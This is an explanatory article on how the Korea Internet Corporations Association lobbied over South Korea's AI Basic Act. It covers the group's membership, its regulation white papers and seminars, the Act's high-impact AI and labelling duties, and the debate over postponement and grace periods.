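# The Korea Internet Corporations Association and South Korea's AI Basic Act

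## The association, its members and how it lobbies

The Korea Internet Corporations Association (한국인터넷기업협회, or 인기협 for short), founded in 2000, is the trade body of internet companies operating in South Korea. Its members include the largest domestic platforms (Naver, Kakao and Coupang) and the Korean arms of Google, Meta and Netflix. Since late 2024 it has also lobbied on the AI Basic Act (in full, the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of Trust), which supports the AI industry and imposes duties on AI businesses. The National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, passed the Act on 26 December 2024. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

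The association had opposed ex-ante regulation of online platforms for years before it took up the Act. Such regulation sets rules that bind designated companies in advance, rather than imposing penalties after an authority has proved a violation. The association's president, Park Sung-ho, restated that opposition in July 2026 in the ETNews article *디지털 시대의 입법* (2026).

Three public bodies matter most to the association's lobbying. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) drafts and enforces the rules under the AI Basic Act, and its minister draws up a national AI plan every three years. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) is the competition authority and the main sponsor of platform regulation. The National Assembly's science and broadcasting committee examines bills in MSIT's field before they go to the Judiciary Committee and the full chamber. The science and broadcasting committee approved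 the AI bill, which merged 19 proposals, on 26 November 2024.

### Members and leadership

The association represents over 200 technology firms, according to *Big Tech, local giants brace for Korea's major antitrust clampdown* (Lee Jae-lim and Park Eun-jee, 2024). Power inside it lies with eleven vice-chair companies, which take part in board resolutions. Four of them were foreign at the end of 2023: Google Korea, Netflix, Meta Korea and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The Asia Business Daily's *Google Korea Returns as Vice Chairman Member of Korea Internet Corporations Association* reports that Google first became a vice-chair company in 2008 and gave up the position in 2013, amid a backlash over restrictions on taking Korean map data abroad and conflicts with local IT firms. The board readmitted it as a vice-chair company on 1 December 2023, and some observers expected the foreign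 companies to gain influence over the association as a result. If the board decides by simple majority, the four foreign companies cannot pass a resolution alone, but they could decide one on which the other seven disagree.

Domestic platforms such as Naver therefore belong to the same association as American competitors such as Google, and their interests coincide on ex-ante regulation. In January 2024 the KFTC was preparing a Platform Competition Promotion Act, under which it would designate a few dominant platforms and fine them up to 10 percent of annual revenue for practices such as favouring their own products. Kim Min-chen, a planning director at the association, objected that the rule would single out companies beforehand and make them prove that their business was lawful.

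The interests of the association's Korean and foreign members diverge over enforcement. Kim Sung-hwan, an economist at Ajou University who does not speak for the association, told Lee and Park Eun-jee that the KFTC could not inspect the revenues of foreign operators and would have to presume a figure when setting a fine. If so, the same rule would cost a Korean company more than an American one. Koreans in the industry use the term "reverse discrimination" for the claim that a regulation burdens domestic companies more than foreign rivals, usually because the authorities find it harder to enforce abroad. The state can address this by dropping the rule or by enforcing it harder against foreign companies. Naver and Kakao could accept either, but Google and Meta have reason to want only the first, and an association with both groups on its board will find the first much easier to agree on. This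 is an inference from the make-up of the board, whose deliberations are not public, but it fits the association's habit of using reverse discrimination as an argument against new rules.

American members can also lobby through the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea, which lobbied on the same bill. When the KFTC came to the chamber's offices that January to explain its plans to global technology companies, Google, Meta and Apple stayed away in protest. Korean platforms have no embassy-backed chamber of that kind at home, so the association probably matters more to them.

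For its first two decades the association drew its presidents from member companies. The last was Han Seong-suk, then chief executive of Naver. In early 2021 the board unanimously nominated Park Sung-ho, the secretary-general, and about two weeks later an online general meeting elected Park as the association's 14th president. Park was the first full-time president to come from the secretariat, according to Buaeri's *KIPA Appoints Park Seong-ho as New Secretary-General and Association President*. The change gave the association a spokesperson who did not represent any one company, which is useful because its members compete with one another.

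Park still held the post in September 2026, when the association opened a branch in Gwangju, its fourth outside the capital after Busan, Daegu and Chungcheong, according to Park Seo-rin's *인기협, '전남광주지회' 설립…지니소프트가 담당* (2026). Han had gone into government, first as minister for small businesses and from July 2026 as prime minister. The Digital Economy Alliance, a coalition of digital-industry groups, welcomed the appointment and cited Han's years at Naver and at the association as reasons to expect a bridge between government and industry, according to Park Seo-rin's *디지털경제연합 "한성숙 총리 임명 환영…정부와 가교 역할해줄 것"* (2026). Having a former association president in high office may make it easier for the association to get a hearing, but it does not show that the government will do what the association asks.

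The reports of Park's election and Google's return do not give the association's budget or scale of dues, so they do not show how much of its money comes from foreign members. English-language journalists use several names for the association, and The Asia Business Daily alone has printed K-Internet, KICA, KIPA and KIPRA.

### How it makes its case

The association's lobbying includes taking part in formal proceedings and publishing research. It issued a paper on the AI Basic Act in December 2024, the month the Act passed, and testified at a hearing on the Act in February 2025. Its Digital Economy Research Institute published a white paper on digital-asset policy in March 2026.

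The association's written opinions on individual bills are more pointed. In August 2026 it and the Korea Online Shopping Association each called for a complete rethink of an amendment to the law on cooperation between large and small companies. Song Jae-bong, a ruling-party lawmaker, had proposed official surveys of platforms, disclosure of transaction information and an index rating how platforms treat their smaller partners. The two groups said these measures would add to companies' burdens and could lead to reverse discrimination against Korean platforms. The opinions became public because ETNews obtained them, as Byun Sang-geun explains in *온라인유통·플랫폼업계, 상생협력법 정면 반발…개정안 전면 재검토 요구* (2026). The association's press releases and events therefore don't show everything it sends to lawmakers.

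Seminars are the association's most visible form of lobbying. It often holds them at the National Assembly, with a member as host. For example, it announced a seminar on promoting the games industry for 11 November 2026, hosted by the lawmaker Cho Seung-rae (Ahn Hee-jung, *인터넷기업협회, 11일 국회서 게임산업 진흥 정책 세미나 개최*, 2026). The lawmaker gains an audience and expert speakers, and the association gets its subject onto the Assembly's calendar.

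Guests' views at these events are easily mistaken for the association's own. On 22 September 2026 it held a seminar on platform competitiveness with the Digital Platform Policy Forum and a society of ICT lawyers. Speakers recommended self-regulation, meaning standards that companies set and apply themselves with little or no legal compulsion. They wanted MSIT, which the government had by then raised to the rank of a deputy prime minister's ministry, to coordinate platform policy across departments. Byun Sang-geun's (2026) headline, *온플법 재점화 속 “AI 시대 플랫폼 정책, 사전규제보다 자율규제로” 산학연 한 목소리*, described industry, academia and research institutes as speaking with one voice. The speakers may really have agreed, but because an industry body helped to organise the event, their agreement is weak evidence of what Korean academics think in general.

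### The regulation white paper

Each year the association publishes an *Internet Industry Regulation White Paper*, which combines economic statistics with an assessment of pending bills. At a press conference in Seoul on 23 April 2025, Park presented the fourth edition and called for a three-year postponement of the AI Basic Act. The most widely reported figure was the 492 bills to regulate the internet industry that lawmakers proposed in the 21st National Assembly, whose four-year term began in mid-2020. About eight in ten of those bills lapsed when the term ended. The association concluded that the bills had lacked substance, according to The Asia Business Daily's *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations*.

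The count does support one complaint, that a company's lawyers had to read about ten new bills a month for four years without knowing which would survive. Around 100 did not lapse, so companies could not safely have ignored them all. According to accounts the association gathered for the 2025 edition, this leads companies to put off decisions on new services while a regulatory debate drags on, and some respondents feared that hiring more legal staff would take resources from research and development.

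The expiry rate is a poor measure of quality, though. A bill can lapse because it is badly drafted, but also because the parties are deadlocked, a committee runs out of time, or an industry association campaigned against it. The association opposed many of the bills it now counts, and each one it helped stop would raise the rate. A bill that lapses may also contain a sound idea. Lawmakers first proposed an AI framework law in July 2020, at the start of the 21st Assembly, which ended without passing one. The next Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, whose support for the industry Park has welcomed. The rate of eight in ten is also hard to interpret without the rate for all bills in the same term, because if most bills of every kind lapsed, the problem would not be specific to internet bills.

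The 2025 edition partly answered this objection by scoring the bills themselves. In several important groups, including e-commerce, online platforms and telecommunications, more than half of the assessed bills scored 25 points or less, DigitalToday reported. The assessors found that many bills did not clearly define whom they would regulate or left unresolved how they would fit with existing law. Critics can check for these faults by reading the bills, so they make a better argument than the expiry rate does.

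The white paper's economic figures also need care. The association put the internet industry's 2024 revenue at 718.8 trillion won, equal to about 28 percent of South Korea's gross domestic product. That comparison overstates the industry's share of the economy, because revenue counts a product again each time one company sells it to another, while GDP counts only the value added at each step. MSIT's 2023 survey put the sales of the digital industry, a wider category, at 1,261 trillion won, or 14.5 percent of the sales of all industries. That implies total sales of about 8,700 trillion won, more than three times GDP, and the internet industry's revenue is about 8 percent of that total. The association also reported growth of 9.0 percent for 2024, but the previous edition gave revenue of 632 trillion won for 2023, which would make the increase nearly 14 percent. Presumably the statisticians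 revised the earlier figure or changed their definition of the industry.

### The June 2026 seminar and legislative impact assessment

By 2026 the association had developed its criticism of individual bills into a proposal for changing how the National Assembly makes law. On 30 June it held a seminar on the quality of digital legislation at the National Assembly Research Service, which supplies lawmakers with policy analysis. The research service co-hosted the seminar with Lee Jeong-mun and Cho In-cheol of the Democratic Party and Kim Jae-seop of the People Power Party. With a parliamentary office and lawmakers from both main parties as co-hosts, the association could present its proposal as a procedural reform, which is easier to support across party lines than a demand for lighter regulation.

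The association proposed legislative impact assessment, a review inside parliament of a bill's likely effects and side effects before it becomes law. According to Ryu Seung-hyun's *인기협, 디지털 산업 규제 입법 개선 방향 찾는다* (2026), the association complained that lawmakers respond to each new controversy with a bill to control companies in advance and never weigh the bill's costs against its benefits. The headline of Edaily's *디지털 규제 입법 평균 25점”…인기협, ‘사전 정책검토 의무화’ 세미나 개최* (2026) suggests that the association wanted the review to be compulsory.

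Two weeks later, the column *디지털 산업 미래 이끌 입법 패러다임의 전환* (2026) by Hwang Sung-gi, a Hanyang University law professor who sat on the panel, gave the fullest account of what an assessor might look for. He wrote that a bill's means must have a logical or causal connection with its purpose. The bill's regulatory, administrative and social costs must not be excessive, however good the purpose, and it must not contradict itself or other laws. For the August 2026 amendment on platforms and their smaller partners, an assessor would, for example, ask whether publishing transaction information improves the terms that sellers get, what the information costs to compile, and whether existing law already requires it.

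None of those questions favours industry in itself, and an honest assessment could embarrass the association by finding that a rule it opposes is inexpensive and effective. Hwang argues that predictable rules may matter more to digital companies than how strict the rules are, and a review before enactment would help make rules predictable. However, a company can estimate its compliance costs fairly easily, while the benefits of a consumer protection rule are harder to measure because they are spread over millions of users and may consist of harms that never happen. A compulsory review also takes time, and the delay benefits anyone who prefers the current law. Unless someone assesses the harm of inaction just as carefully, the procedure will favour inaction. Much would depend on who carries out the review and whether a bad result could delay a bill. The research service is a more plausible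 reviewer than any ministry or trade body because it works for the lawmakers.

The seminar again used the bill scores as evidence, but published accounts of them differ. According to the announcement, ten experts gave the 21st Assembly's digital regulation bills an average of 25.3 points out of 100. Byun Sang-geun (2026), in *디지털산업 법안 평가하니 고작 26점…전문가들 “규제 실증 강화해야”*, reported an average of 26.1 for the 22nd Assembly, on criteria that included legal soundness, fit with industry and technology, and means of enforcement. Both figures may be right, in which case the quality of bills hardly changed from one Assembly to the next. However, the expiry rate of over 80 percent reported with them cannot describe the 22nd Assembly, because its term runs until 2028 and its bills have not yet expired. An average of 25 or 26 is also hard to interpret unless the same experts score bills in other fields on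 the same scale. Digital bills may be unusually bad, or few bills of any kind may do well on this test.

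## Which AI the law should cover

### The bills of 2023 and 2024

Few public records show the association taking part in the debate on the AI bills before they became law. Lawmakers proposed eleven AI bills in the 21st National Assembly, and on 14 February 2023 a subcommittee of the science and broadcasting committee approved a consolidated version. Its most disputed clause was the principle of "allow first, regulate later", under which companies could bring AI to market and the state would step in only afterwards. MSIT wanted to keep the principle. Civic groups attacked it, and in August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, recommended that the Assembly delete it. The bill lapsed in 2024, and the next Assembly dropped the principle during its own review, according to law professor Sangchul Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026).

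No known statement by the association supports or opposes that principle. Support would fit its long opposition to ex-ante regulation, and it may have lobbied in private, but neither is evidence of what it asked for. Other groups' positions are better documented. BSA, an American software association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, sent the committee and MSIT a written opinion on one of the bills on 13 February 2023, the day before the subcommittee's vote (BSA, 2023).

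At the time, the association was complaining about internet bills in general. Its April 2024 white paper assessed 139 of them from the previous year and criticised their ambiguous terms. The Asia Business Daily's *'Flying Proposals' Rampant* credits the paper to "KISA", but the title and date fit the association's annual series. The article also reports that lawmakers had completed about 10 percent of those internet bills, against 30 percent of all bills in that Assembly, a comparison missing from the association's later figures. This supports the association's claim that internet bills do worse than others, though bills from 2023 had also had less time than most.

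In early December 2024, as the vote on the merged bill approached, unnamed industry sources told Park Seong-gyu of the news site MyDaily that the term "high-impact AI" was unclear and that the new rules might overlap with existing ones. The association published a similar complaint on 31 December, five days after the Act passed. By then the chair of the Judiciary Committee had urged members to pass the bill and fix it by amendment. An MSIT official made the same argument the following March, in The Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*. The association could no longer change the bill, but it could still influence the enforcement decree, the government regulation that fills in the Act's details.

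### High-impact AI and its duties

A system counts as high-impact AI only if it meets two conditions together. It must be capable of significantly affecting human life, physical safety or basic rights, and someone must use it in an area that Article 2 lists. The translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), has ten such areas:

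- energy supply, drinking water, and nuclear materials and facilities
- health care services and medical devices
- transport
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and lending
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- the assessment of pupils

An eleventh item lets the government add areas by decree.

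The Act places its duties on "AI business operators", which are companies that develop and provide AI and companies that use a developer's AI to offer products or services. MSIT, rather than the Act, divided the duties between these two groups, through its rules and guidelines. Sangchul Park sets out the division as follows.

| Article | Duty | AI concerned | Who carries it, on MSIT's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
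| 31 | Tell users in advance that a service runs on AI; mark generated content | High-impact and generative AI for the notice, generative AI for the mark | Companies offering the product or service |
| 33 | Review in advance whether the AI is high-impact | Any AI on offer | Developers |
| 34 | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight, keep records | High-impact AI | Both |
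| 35 | Try to assess effects on basic rights in advance | High-impact AI | Companies offering the product or service |

Of these duties, those in Article 34 are binding, although a company has to explain its AI's results only as far as is technically feasible. Article 35 requires only that a company make an effort. Under Article 33, a company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact may ask MSIT to confirm whether it is. MSIT can investigate under Article 40, and it can order a company to correct or suspend a violation.

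Some early press accounts also said Article 30 required prior inspection and certification. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version of the Act, as amended in January 2026, the title of Article 30 refers to support for verification and certification, and the advance review is in Article 33.

### The association's five complaints

The association's Digital Economy Research Institute titled its 31 December paper *Promotion Laws That Block Industry*. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*, the institute complained of vague scope, heavy compliance costs, investigations based only on a complaint, weak support for industry, and stricter rules than those of the United States and Japan. On 25 February 2025 the association's president, Park Sung-ho, testified before the science and broadcasting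 committee on scope, labelling and investigations, and asked for a delay.

The institute objected that the "significant impact" test has no specific standards, so a developer cannot tell early on whether the rules will apply. This overlooks the other half of the definition, a list of areas from which a developer of video-game characters can see that its product is very unlikely to qualify. The duty to review also arises when a company provides its AI, not when it builds a prototype, although an investor will want to know the answer sooner. The complaint is sound within the listed areas, because the Act does not define "significant" and the phrase "such as hiring and lending" leaves open what else belongs in that category.

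MSIT responded with a guideline, published on 22 January 2026, that defines the category very narrowly. It covers hiring only when the process is fully automated, and cars only from Level 4, at which the car drives itself without relying on a human to take over. Article 34 binds very few companies for now. The ministry indicated that little besides such cars currently qualifies, and the enforcement decree exempts self-driving cars from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with the law of their own sector. The decree treats digital medical products, nuclear facilities and self-navigating ships the same way.

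The boundary is still not secure, because such guidelines are non-binding, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, and the courts would make the final decision. Park Sung-ho had warned the committee that companies would struggle to respond quickly if officials settled the meaning of "high-impact" in subordinate rules or case by case, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor who testified independently of the association, also thought the concept was uncertain.

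**Compliance cost.** The institute argued that risk assessment, certification and advance evaluation would burden companies and delay product launches. The cost across the industry is probably not large, because few systems qualify as high-impact and the law only requires companies to make an effort to carry out the impact assessment. The labelling requirement, however, applies to every company that offers generative AI to customers. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Seungmin Helen Lee, 2026) reports the best-known figure on readiness, from a December 2025 Startup Alliance survey in which 98 percent of 101 AI startups did not feel ready to comply. That is good evidence that startups are worried, but compliance may still cost an unprepared company little.

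At the hearing, Park Sung-ho said the Act made it difficult to grant broad exemptions from labelling, and he asked for them in subordinate rules. This is in some tension with his warning about leaving the definition of high-impact AI to such rules, though a company might reasonably want its duties fixed in statute and its exemptions easy to extend. Under the final rules, companies need not notify users when the use of AI is obvious or only for internal work, and they may mark content in a form that only machines can read.

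A company that chooses the machine-readable mark must still tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Exemptions matter for audio, for example, because a spoken notice could take up much of a clip that lasts a few seconds. In an app, a line of text beside the player would presumably be enough.

On investigations, the association reads the Act correctly. Article 40 lets officials visit a company and examine its books and documents after receiving only a complaint or report, which a competitor could file in bad faith. Park Sung-ho acknowledged MSIT's promise to use the power sparingly but asked the committee to make sure that companies' rights were safe. The ministry has since limited investigations during the Act's first year to serious matters such as deaths or human rights abuses. The power remains in the Act, however, and a later minister can reverse this policy.

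There is a case for a low threshold, since someone wronged by an AI system can rarely prove a violation without the company's records. Limiting what officials may demand would address the association's concern better than barring them from acting on complaints. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, proposes similar limits, under which MSIT would request only information strictly necessary to check compliance and would protect trade secrets.

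The complaint that the Act gives industry too little support is the least convincing. Articles 13 to 26 provide for research funding, training data, help for startups, industrial clusters, test facilities and data centres, and later amendments added help with the cost of using AI products. ITIF, which strongly criticises the Act's regulatory half, praised these provisions as systematic and forward-looking. It put the government's AI budget for 2026 at 10.1 trillion won, up from 3.3 trillion the year before. The institute could reply that most of these articles only authorise spending, and that Article 17 gives priority to small and medium-sized companies, which excludes the association's largest members. But Park Sung-ho himself told the committee that the support provisions should go ahead first, which makes little sense if they offer too little to matter.

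The institute contrasted a Korean law modelled on the European Union's AI Act with more autonomous regimes in the United States and Japan, and warned of a widening technological gap. It was right about Japan, whose 2025 AI law relies on guidance and cooperation rather than penalties. The United States still has no general federal AI law, but some states have passed their own. California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026, and Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but later postponed its start to June 2026. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

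Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Korean Act prohibits no uses of AI, and its penalties are far lower. However, its duty to notify users is broader, and the EU has postponed its rules for AI in hiring and credit scoring until December 2027. Figures that MSIT presented at the February hearing put Europe 1.0 years behind the United States in AI, South Korea 1.3 and Japan 1.5. They came from a survey in March 2024, before any of these laws could have had much effect, so they cannot show whether strict rules slow a country down. They do suggest that a country's position depends on a good deal besides the strictness of its rules.

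### A hiring tool and a shop's chatbot

Hiring is one of the areas the law lists for high-impact AI. Under MSIT's guideline, a tool that rejects every applicant below a certain score with no human involved will probably be high-impact, but one that ranks applicants for a recruiter who then makes the decision probably will not. Companies should not rely too heavily on this distinction. In the column *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, advises closer review wherever AI makes or significantly influences a hiring decision.

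If the tool is high-impact, the developer must review its status and carry out the Article 34 duties. The reseller shares those duties, even if it changes nothing in the product. Both must notify their customer, the recruiting company, and try to assess the tool's effect on basic rights. The recruiting company has no duties under the Act, because MSIT treats it as a "user", meaning someone who receives an AI product or service. The notice and the user-protection plan are meant to protect it.

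The applicant is an "affected person". The Act mentions affected persons in its general principles and in the impact assessment, but it doesn't require companies to notify them. The applicant may have rights under South Korea's data protection law, which gives people rights of consent and information concerning AI, as Yang Seung-yeop notes in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025).

An online shop might connect another company's language model to its customer-service chat. Answering questions about deliveries is not a listed area, so Articles 34 and 35 do not apply. But the shop offers a service using generative AI, which makes it an AI business operator. It must tell customers in advance that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and mark the answers as AI-generated. The notice can go in the terms of use or on the screen, which costs little for a text chatbot.

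MSIT interprets the law to mean that the model's developer doesn't have to label the chatbot for the shop's customers, although it would have to label a chatbot it ran itself. If the shop starts generating product images, the shop must label them, but only the developer may be able to build an invisible watermark into them. And if the shop adapted the chatbot to decide on customers' credit, it might turn an ordinary model into high-impact AI without the developer's knowledge. CCIA (2025), an American trade group for computer and communications companies, asked MSIT to hold the company that makes such a change responsible. The Korea Internet Corporations Association may find it harder to take a position because it has members on both sides of that question.

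### The case for a wider law

Civic groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, wanted a law closer to the EU's, with a list of prohibited uses. When MSIT published its draft decree in November 2025, civil society critics called the regulation "virtually non-existent", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI basic act spark backlash*. Industry representatives replied that regulation would hinder competitiveness in AI. The National Human Rights Commission warned that the decree's lack of clarity would probably create gaps and loopholes.

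The hiring case supports the critics. The company that decides whether to reject an applicant, and knows how much weight it gives the ranking, has no duty under the Act, while a reseller that may never meet an applicant does. Sangchul Park reaches a similar conclusion, although he wants lighter regulation and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Park, who opposed copying the EU's model and has helped draft proposals to amend the Act, finds that MSIT's rules protect companies that could protect themselves by contract and leave out the people their AI affects.

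The critics' case is weaker on deepfakes. Seungmin Helen Lee points out that the Act's only protection for people whose photographs an AI service turns into sexual images is a required watermark. The Act also does not cover the individuals who make most deepfakes. But South Korea has a separate criminal law on sexual deepfakes and bans election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, and a duty on AI companies would be a poor substitute for either.

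Industry's reply about competitiveness does not answer the point about hiring, because requiring recruiters to tell applicants that software has ranked them would cost little and would not affect the developer's work. A better reply is that a duty on every company that uses AI would reach well beyond the technology sector and duplicate existing employment and data protection law. According to Sangchul Park, MSIT left such companies out because of that concern.

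### The dispute in 2026

By September 2026 companies had sent 461 online enquiries to MSIT's support desk for the Act. Cho Byeo-ri (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that 212 of these concerned transparency, mainly how to comply with Article 31, and 117 asked how to tell whether a system is high-impact. The figures somewhat support the association's complaint of vagueness, since companies were still asking eight months after the guidelines came out. They also suggest that labelling is a more common difficulty in practice than high-impact AI, though the December 2024 paper covered it less. They don't show how many of the questions the desk answered easily. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Cho that the test of "significant impact" should be in binding law, which would give companies more certainty than a ministry notice. Civic groups could want that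 too, though they would set the threshold differently.

Lawmakers proposed nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026, some of which would tighten the law and others loosen it. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (Ahn Se-jun, 2026) describes a bill by Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party that would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling. BSA had asked MSIT for a similar exemption in October 2025. Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party proposed that developers add machine-readable marks and service companies add visible ones, which would solve the shop's problem with its images.

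Other bills would extend the law. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party would classify AI as high-impact if it significantly influences job placement, work allocation or personnel management. Kim Sung-won, also of the People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage AI models that endanger national security or public safety. Positions on how much to regulate therefore do not follow party lines.

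In October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business in general and is separate from the association, sent MSIT 19 requests. The first concerned AI that companies use only internally. A company does not become an AI business operator because its staff summarise documents with a chatbot. The law is less clear about a company that builds its own system and shares it with affiliates, because each affiliate is a separate legal entity. The federation asked MSIT to treat such sharing as internal use if the companies meet security requirements, according to Park Dong-hae (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의*. It also asked for a narrower definition of generative AI because it feared the current one could cover software that only predicts a score. MSIT had published a draft notice on the Article 34 duties in March but had not yet adopted it, and the federation pressed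 the ministry to finish it.

The federation's request on internal AI excludes high-impact systems, so granting it now would remove little protection. It would remove more if Jeon's bill passed, because software that assigns shifts or rates employees is also internal, and the people it affects work for the company that runs it.

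## When enforcement should begin

The press often reports three requests about the AI Basic Act as one call for delay. A postponement changes when the legal duties begin. Phasing in gives different duties different starting dates. During a grace period, the duties already apply, but the government does not impose fines. The Korean word *yuye* can describe any of these, and English-language reports sometimes translate it as "grace period" when the speaker wanted the duties to start later.

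Suppose a company began selling a hiring tool on 2 February 2026, eleven days after the Act took effect. A chatbot interviews applicants, and software rejects the low scorers with no human involved, so the tool uses generative AI and is probably also high-impact AI. Under a three-year postponement, the company would not have to notify customers, label the chatbot's output or prepare a risk plan until January 2029. If lawmakers had phased in the duties, starting with labelling, it would have to notify customers and label the output in February but could prepare the risk plan later. Under a grace period, it must do all three in February, and if it does none of them, it breaks the law but is not fined.

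The requests also require decisions by different bodies. The Act fixes the starting date, so postponing or phasing in the duties requires an amendment by the National Assembly, which passed the Act by 260 votes to 1. MSIT can decide on its own not to impose fines, and it can reverse that decision just as easily.

### The association's position and the postponement bill

At the February 2025 hearing, Park Sung-ho asked for the support provisions to start first and the regulatory provisions to be phased in after two to three years. The Asia Business Daily called this a grace period in English, but Park was asking for the duties themselves to start later.

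On 17 April a group of lawmakers led by Hwang Jung-a of the Democratic Party proposed postponing Articles 31 to 35 for three years. Hwang said premature regulation might make the country lose its chance to become an AI power, according to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025). The bill did not cover Article 36, so large foreign companies with no office in South Korea would still have had to appoint a local representative from January 2026.

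Six days later, Park presented the association's white paper and called for a three-year delay in enforcing the Act. Park described this as an existing position that happened to match the new bill. But according to The Asia Business Daily, Park told reporters that postponement alone might not be the best solution and wanted to study the draft enforcement decree before judging. The association would also ask for exemptions and a clearer scope.

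The doubt was reasonable because a badly designed labelling rule would be just as bad in 2029, and MSIT could grant exemptions by decree without waiting for the Assembly. The press conference is therefore better evidence that the association wanted the rules changed than that it was counting on the bill.

The bill made little progress. In June, days after Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party became president, Hwang said the Assembly was unlikely to review it soon because the new government had not settled its AI policy (Choonsik Yoo, *AI law revision may not proceed quickly*, 2025). On 8 September the government confirmed that the duties would start on time. At the committee's audit on 29 October, Hwang asked for a narrower measure, a three-year grace period on investigations and fines for startups (The Asia Business Daily, *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*). The duties took effect in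 January 2026, so the bill failed in its purpose. It may still be formally pending, since the Assembly's term runs until 2028.

The association has made no known public statement on the draft decree of September and November 2025, or on the grace period that came with it. It may well have sent comments to MSIT, which accepted them by email and post until 22 December, as it does not publish all its written opinions. Its last known position on timing dates from April 2025, before MSIT had published a draft, so it is unclear from the public record whether the association regarded the grace period as a success, a partial concession or a refusal.

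### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 20,000 US dollars. According to the law firm Cooley, a company can be fined for failing to notify users that a service runs on AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. Lacking a risk plan for high-impact AI is not on that list, so MSIT would have to find the breach and order the company to correct it, and could fine the company only if it disobeyed. For high-impact AI, a grace period on investigations therefore matters more than one on fines.

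The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that MSIT's first plan, announced on 17 September 2025, suspended fines for at least a year but still allowed officials to investigate companies and issue corrective orders. The formal draft in November kept the one-year minimum, and the ministry's press release said consultation on the length and details was continuing.

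In a written opinion on 22 December, the software association BSA (2025) objected that a company would still have to comply from the first day, hand over documents, admit inspectors and obey orders. It added that an investigation could expose sensitive information and damage a company's reputation even if no fine followed. BSA asked for a postponement of Articles 31 to 36 instead.

In January 2026 MSIT kept the starting date but extended the grace period to cover investigations, except in extreme cases such as deaths or human rights violations (Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*). Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, says corrective orders are also on hold. For the hiring company in February 2026, this is close to a postponement in practice. The company is still bound by the Act's duties, though, and a customer might cite a breach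 in a contract dispute.

The ministry has not defined the exceptions precisely. A missing label on a chatbot would be very unlikely to qualify. A hiring tool that systematically rejected women might count as a human rights violation, but someone would first have to discover the pattern, and an investigation is one way to do that.

The grace period was still running in December 2026, because it lasts at least one year and that year ends on 22 January 2027. MSIT set no end date when it announced the grace period, and in July Seungmin Helen Lee treated a further extension as an open question.

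### Whether the delay was justified

Park told the February hearing that South Korea would be the first country to apply such a law in full, and that enforcing the rules first could burden the whole industry. The EU legislated earlier but introduced its rules in stages, so the claim about full application is fair. The size of the burden is less clear. Companies in the first country have no foreign practice to copy and may have to redo their work if other countries settle on different standards. However, the Act also binds foreign companies that serve users in South Korea, so Korean platforms' rivals at home must follow the same law. The cost probably falls hardest on small companies that sell only in South Korea, since they cannot spread it over other markets.

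Unfinished guidance is a better reason for delay. The government had promised a final decree by the end of June 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*, but MSIT published its first draft only in September. Comments on the formal draft closed a month before the duties began, and final guidelines came out on the start date.

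The rules also changed during that time. The September draft let companies rely on machine-readable marks alone, but in November MSIT added a requirement to tell people at least once. A company that had planned to use only machine-readable marks then had about ten weeks to change what its users see or hear, and could not be sure that the new wording would remain after the consultation. BSA complained that "at least once" was unclear for services that produce content continuously.

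This justifies some months of preparation after the rules are final, but not three years, and neither Park nor Hwang is on record explaining that figure. More time would not necessarily have made the rules clearer, either. MSIT probably learned which provisions confuse companies partly because the duties applied and companies had to ask. Some confusion remained in November 2026, when Kim Dong-won's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* reported criticism that it was still unclear who owed which duties.

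The EU's example supports phasing in the duties. Its high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, but its lawmakers kept the original date for transparency, and companies have had to identify chatbots and AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, as Lee Kwang-wook explains. *EU AI법 집행 본격화* (Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyuk-woo, 2026) reports that the EU also gained powers that month to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Under Hwang's bill, South Korea's labelling duty would have started nearly two and a half years after the EU's, and its high-impact duties more than a year after the EU's high-risk duties. Korean companies with European customers would have needed labels long before the Korean duty began.

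Park's February request is closer to what the EU did than the April request is. But MSIT reads "high-impact" so narrowly that postponing only the high-impact duties would have helped few companies. The labelling duties affect far more companies, and the EU did not delay its own.

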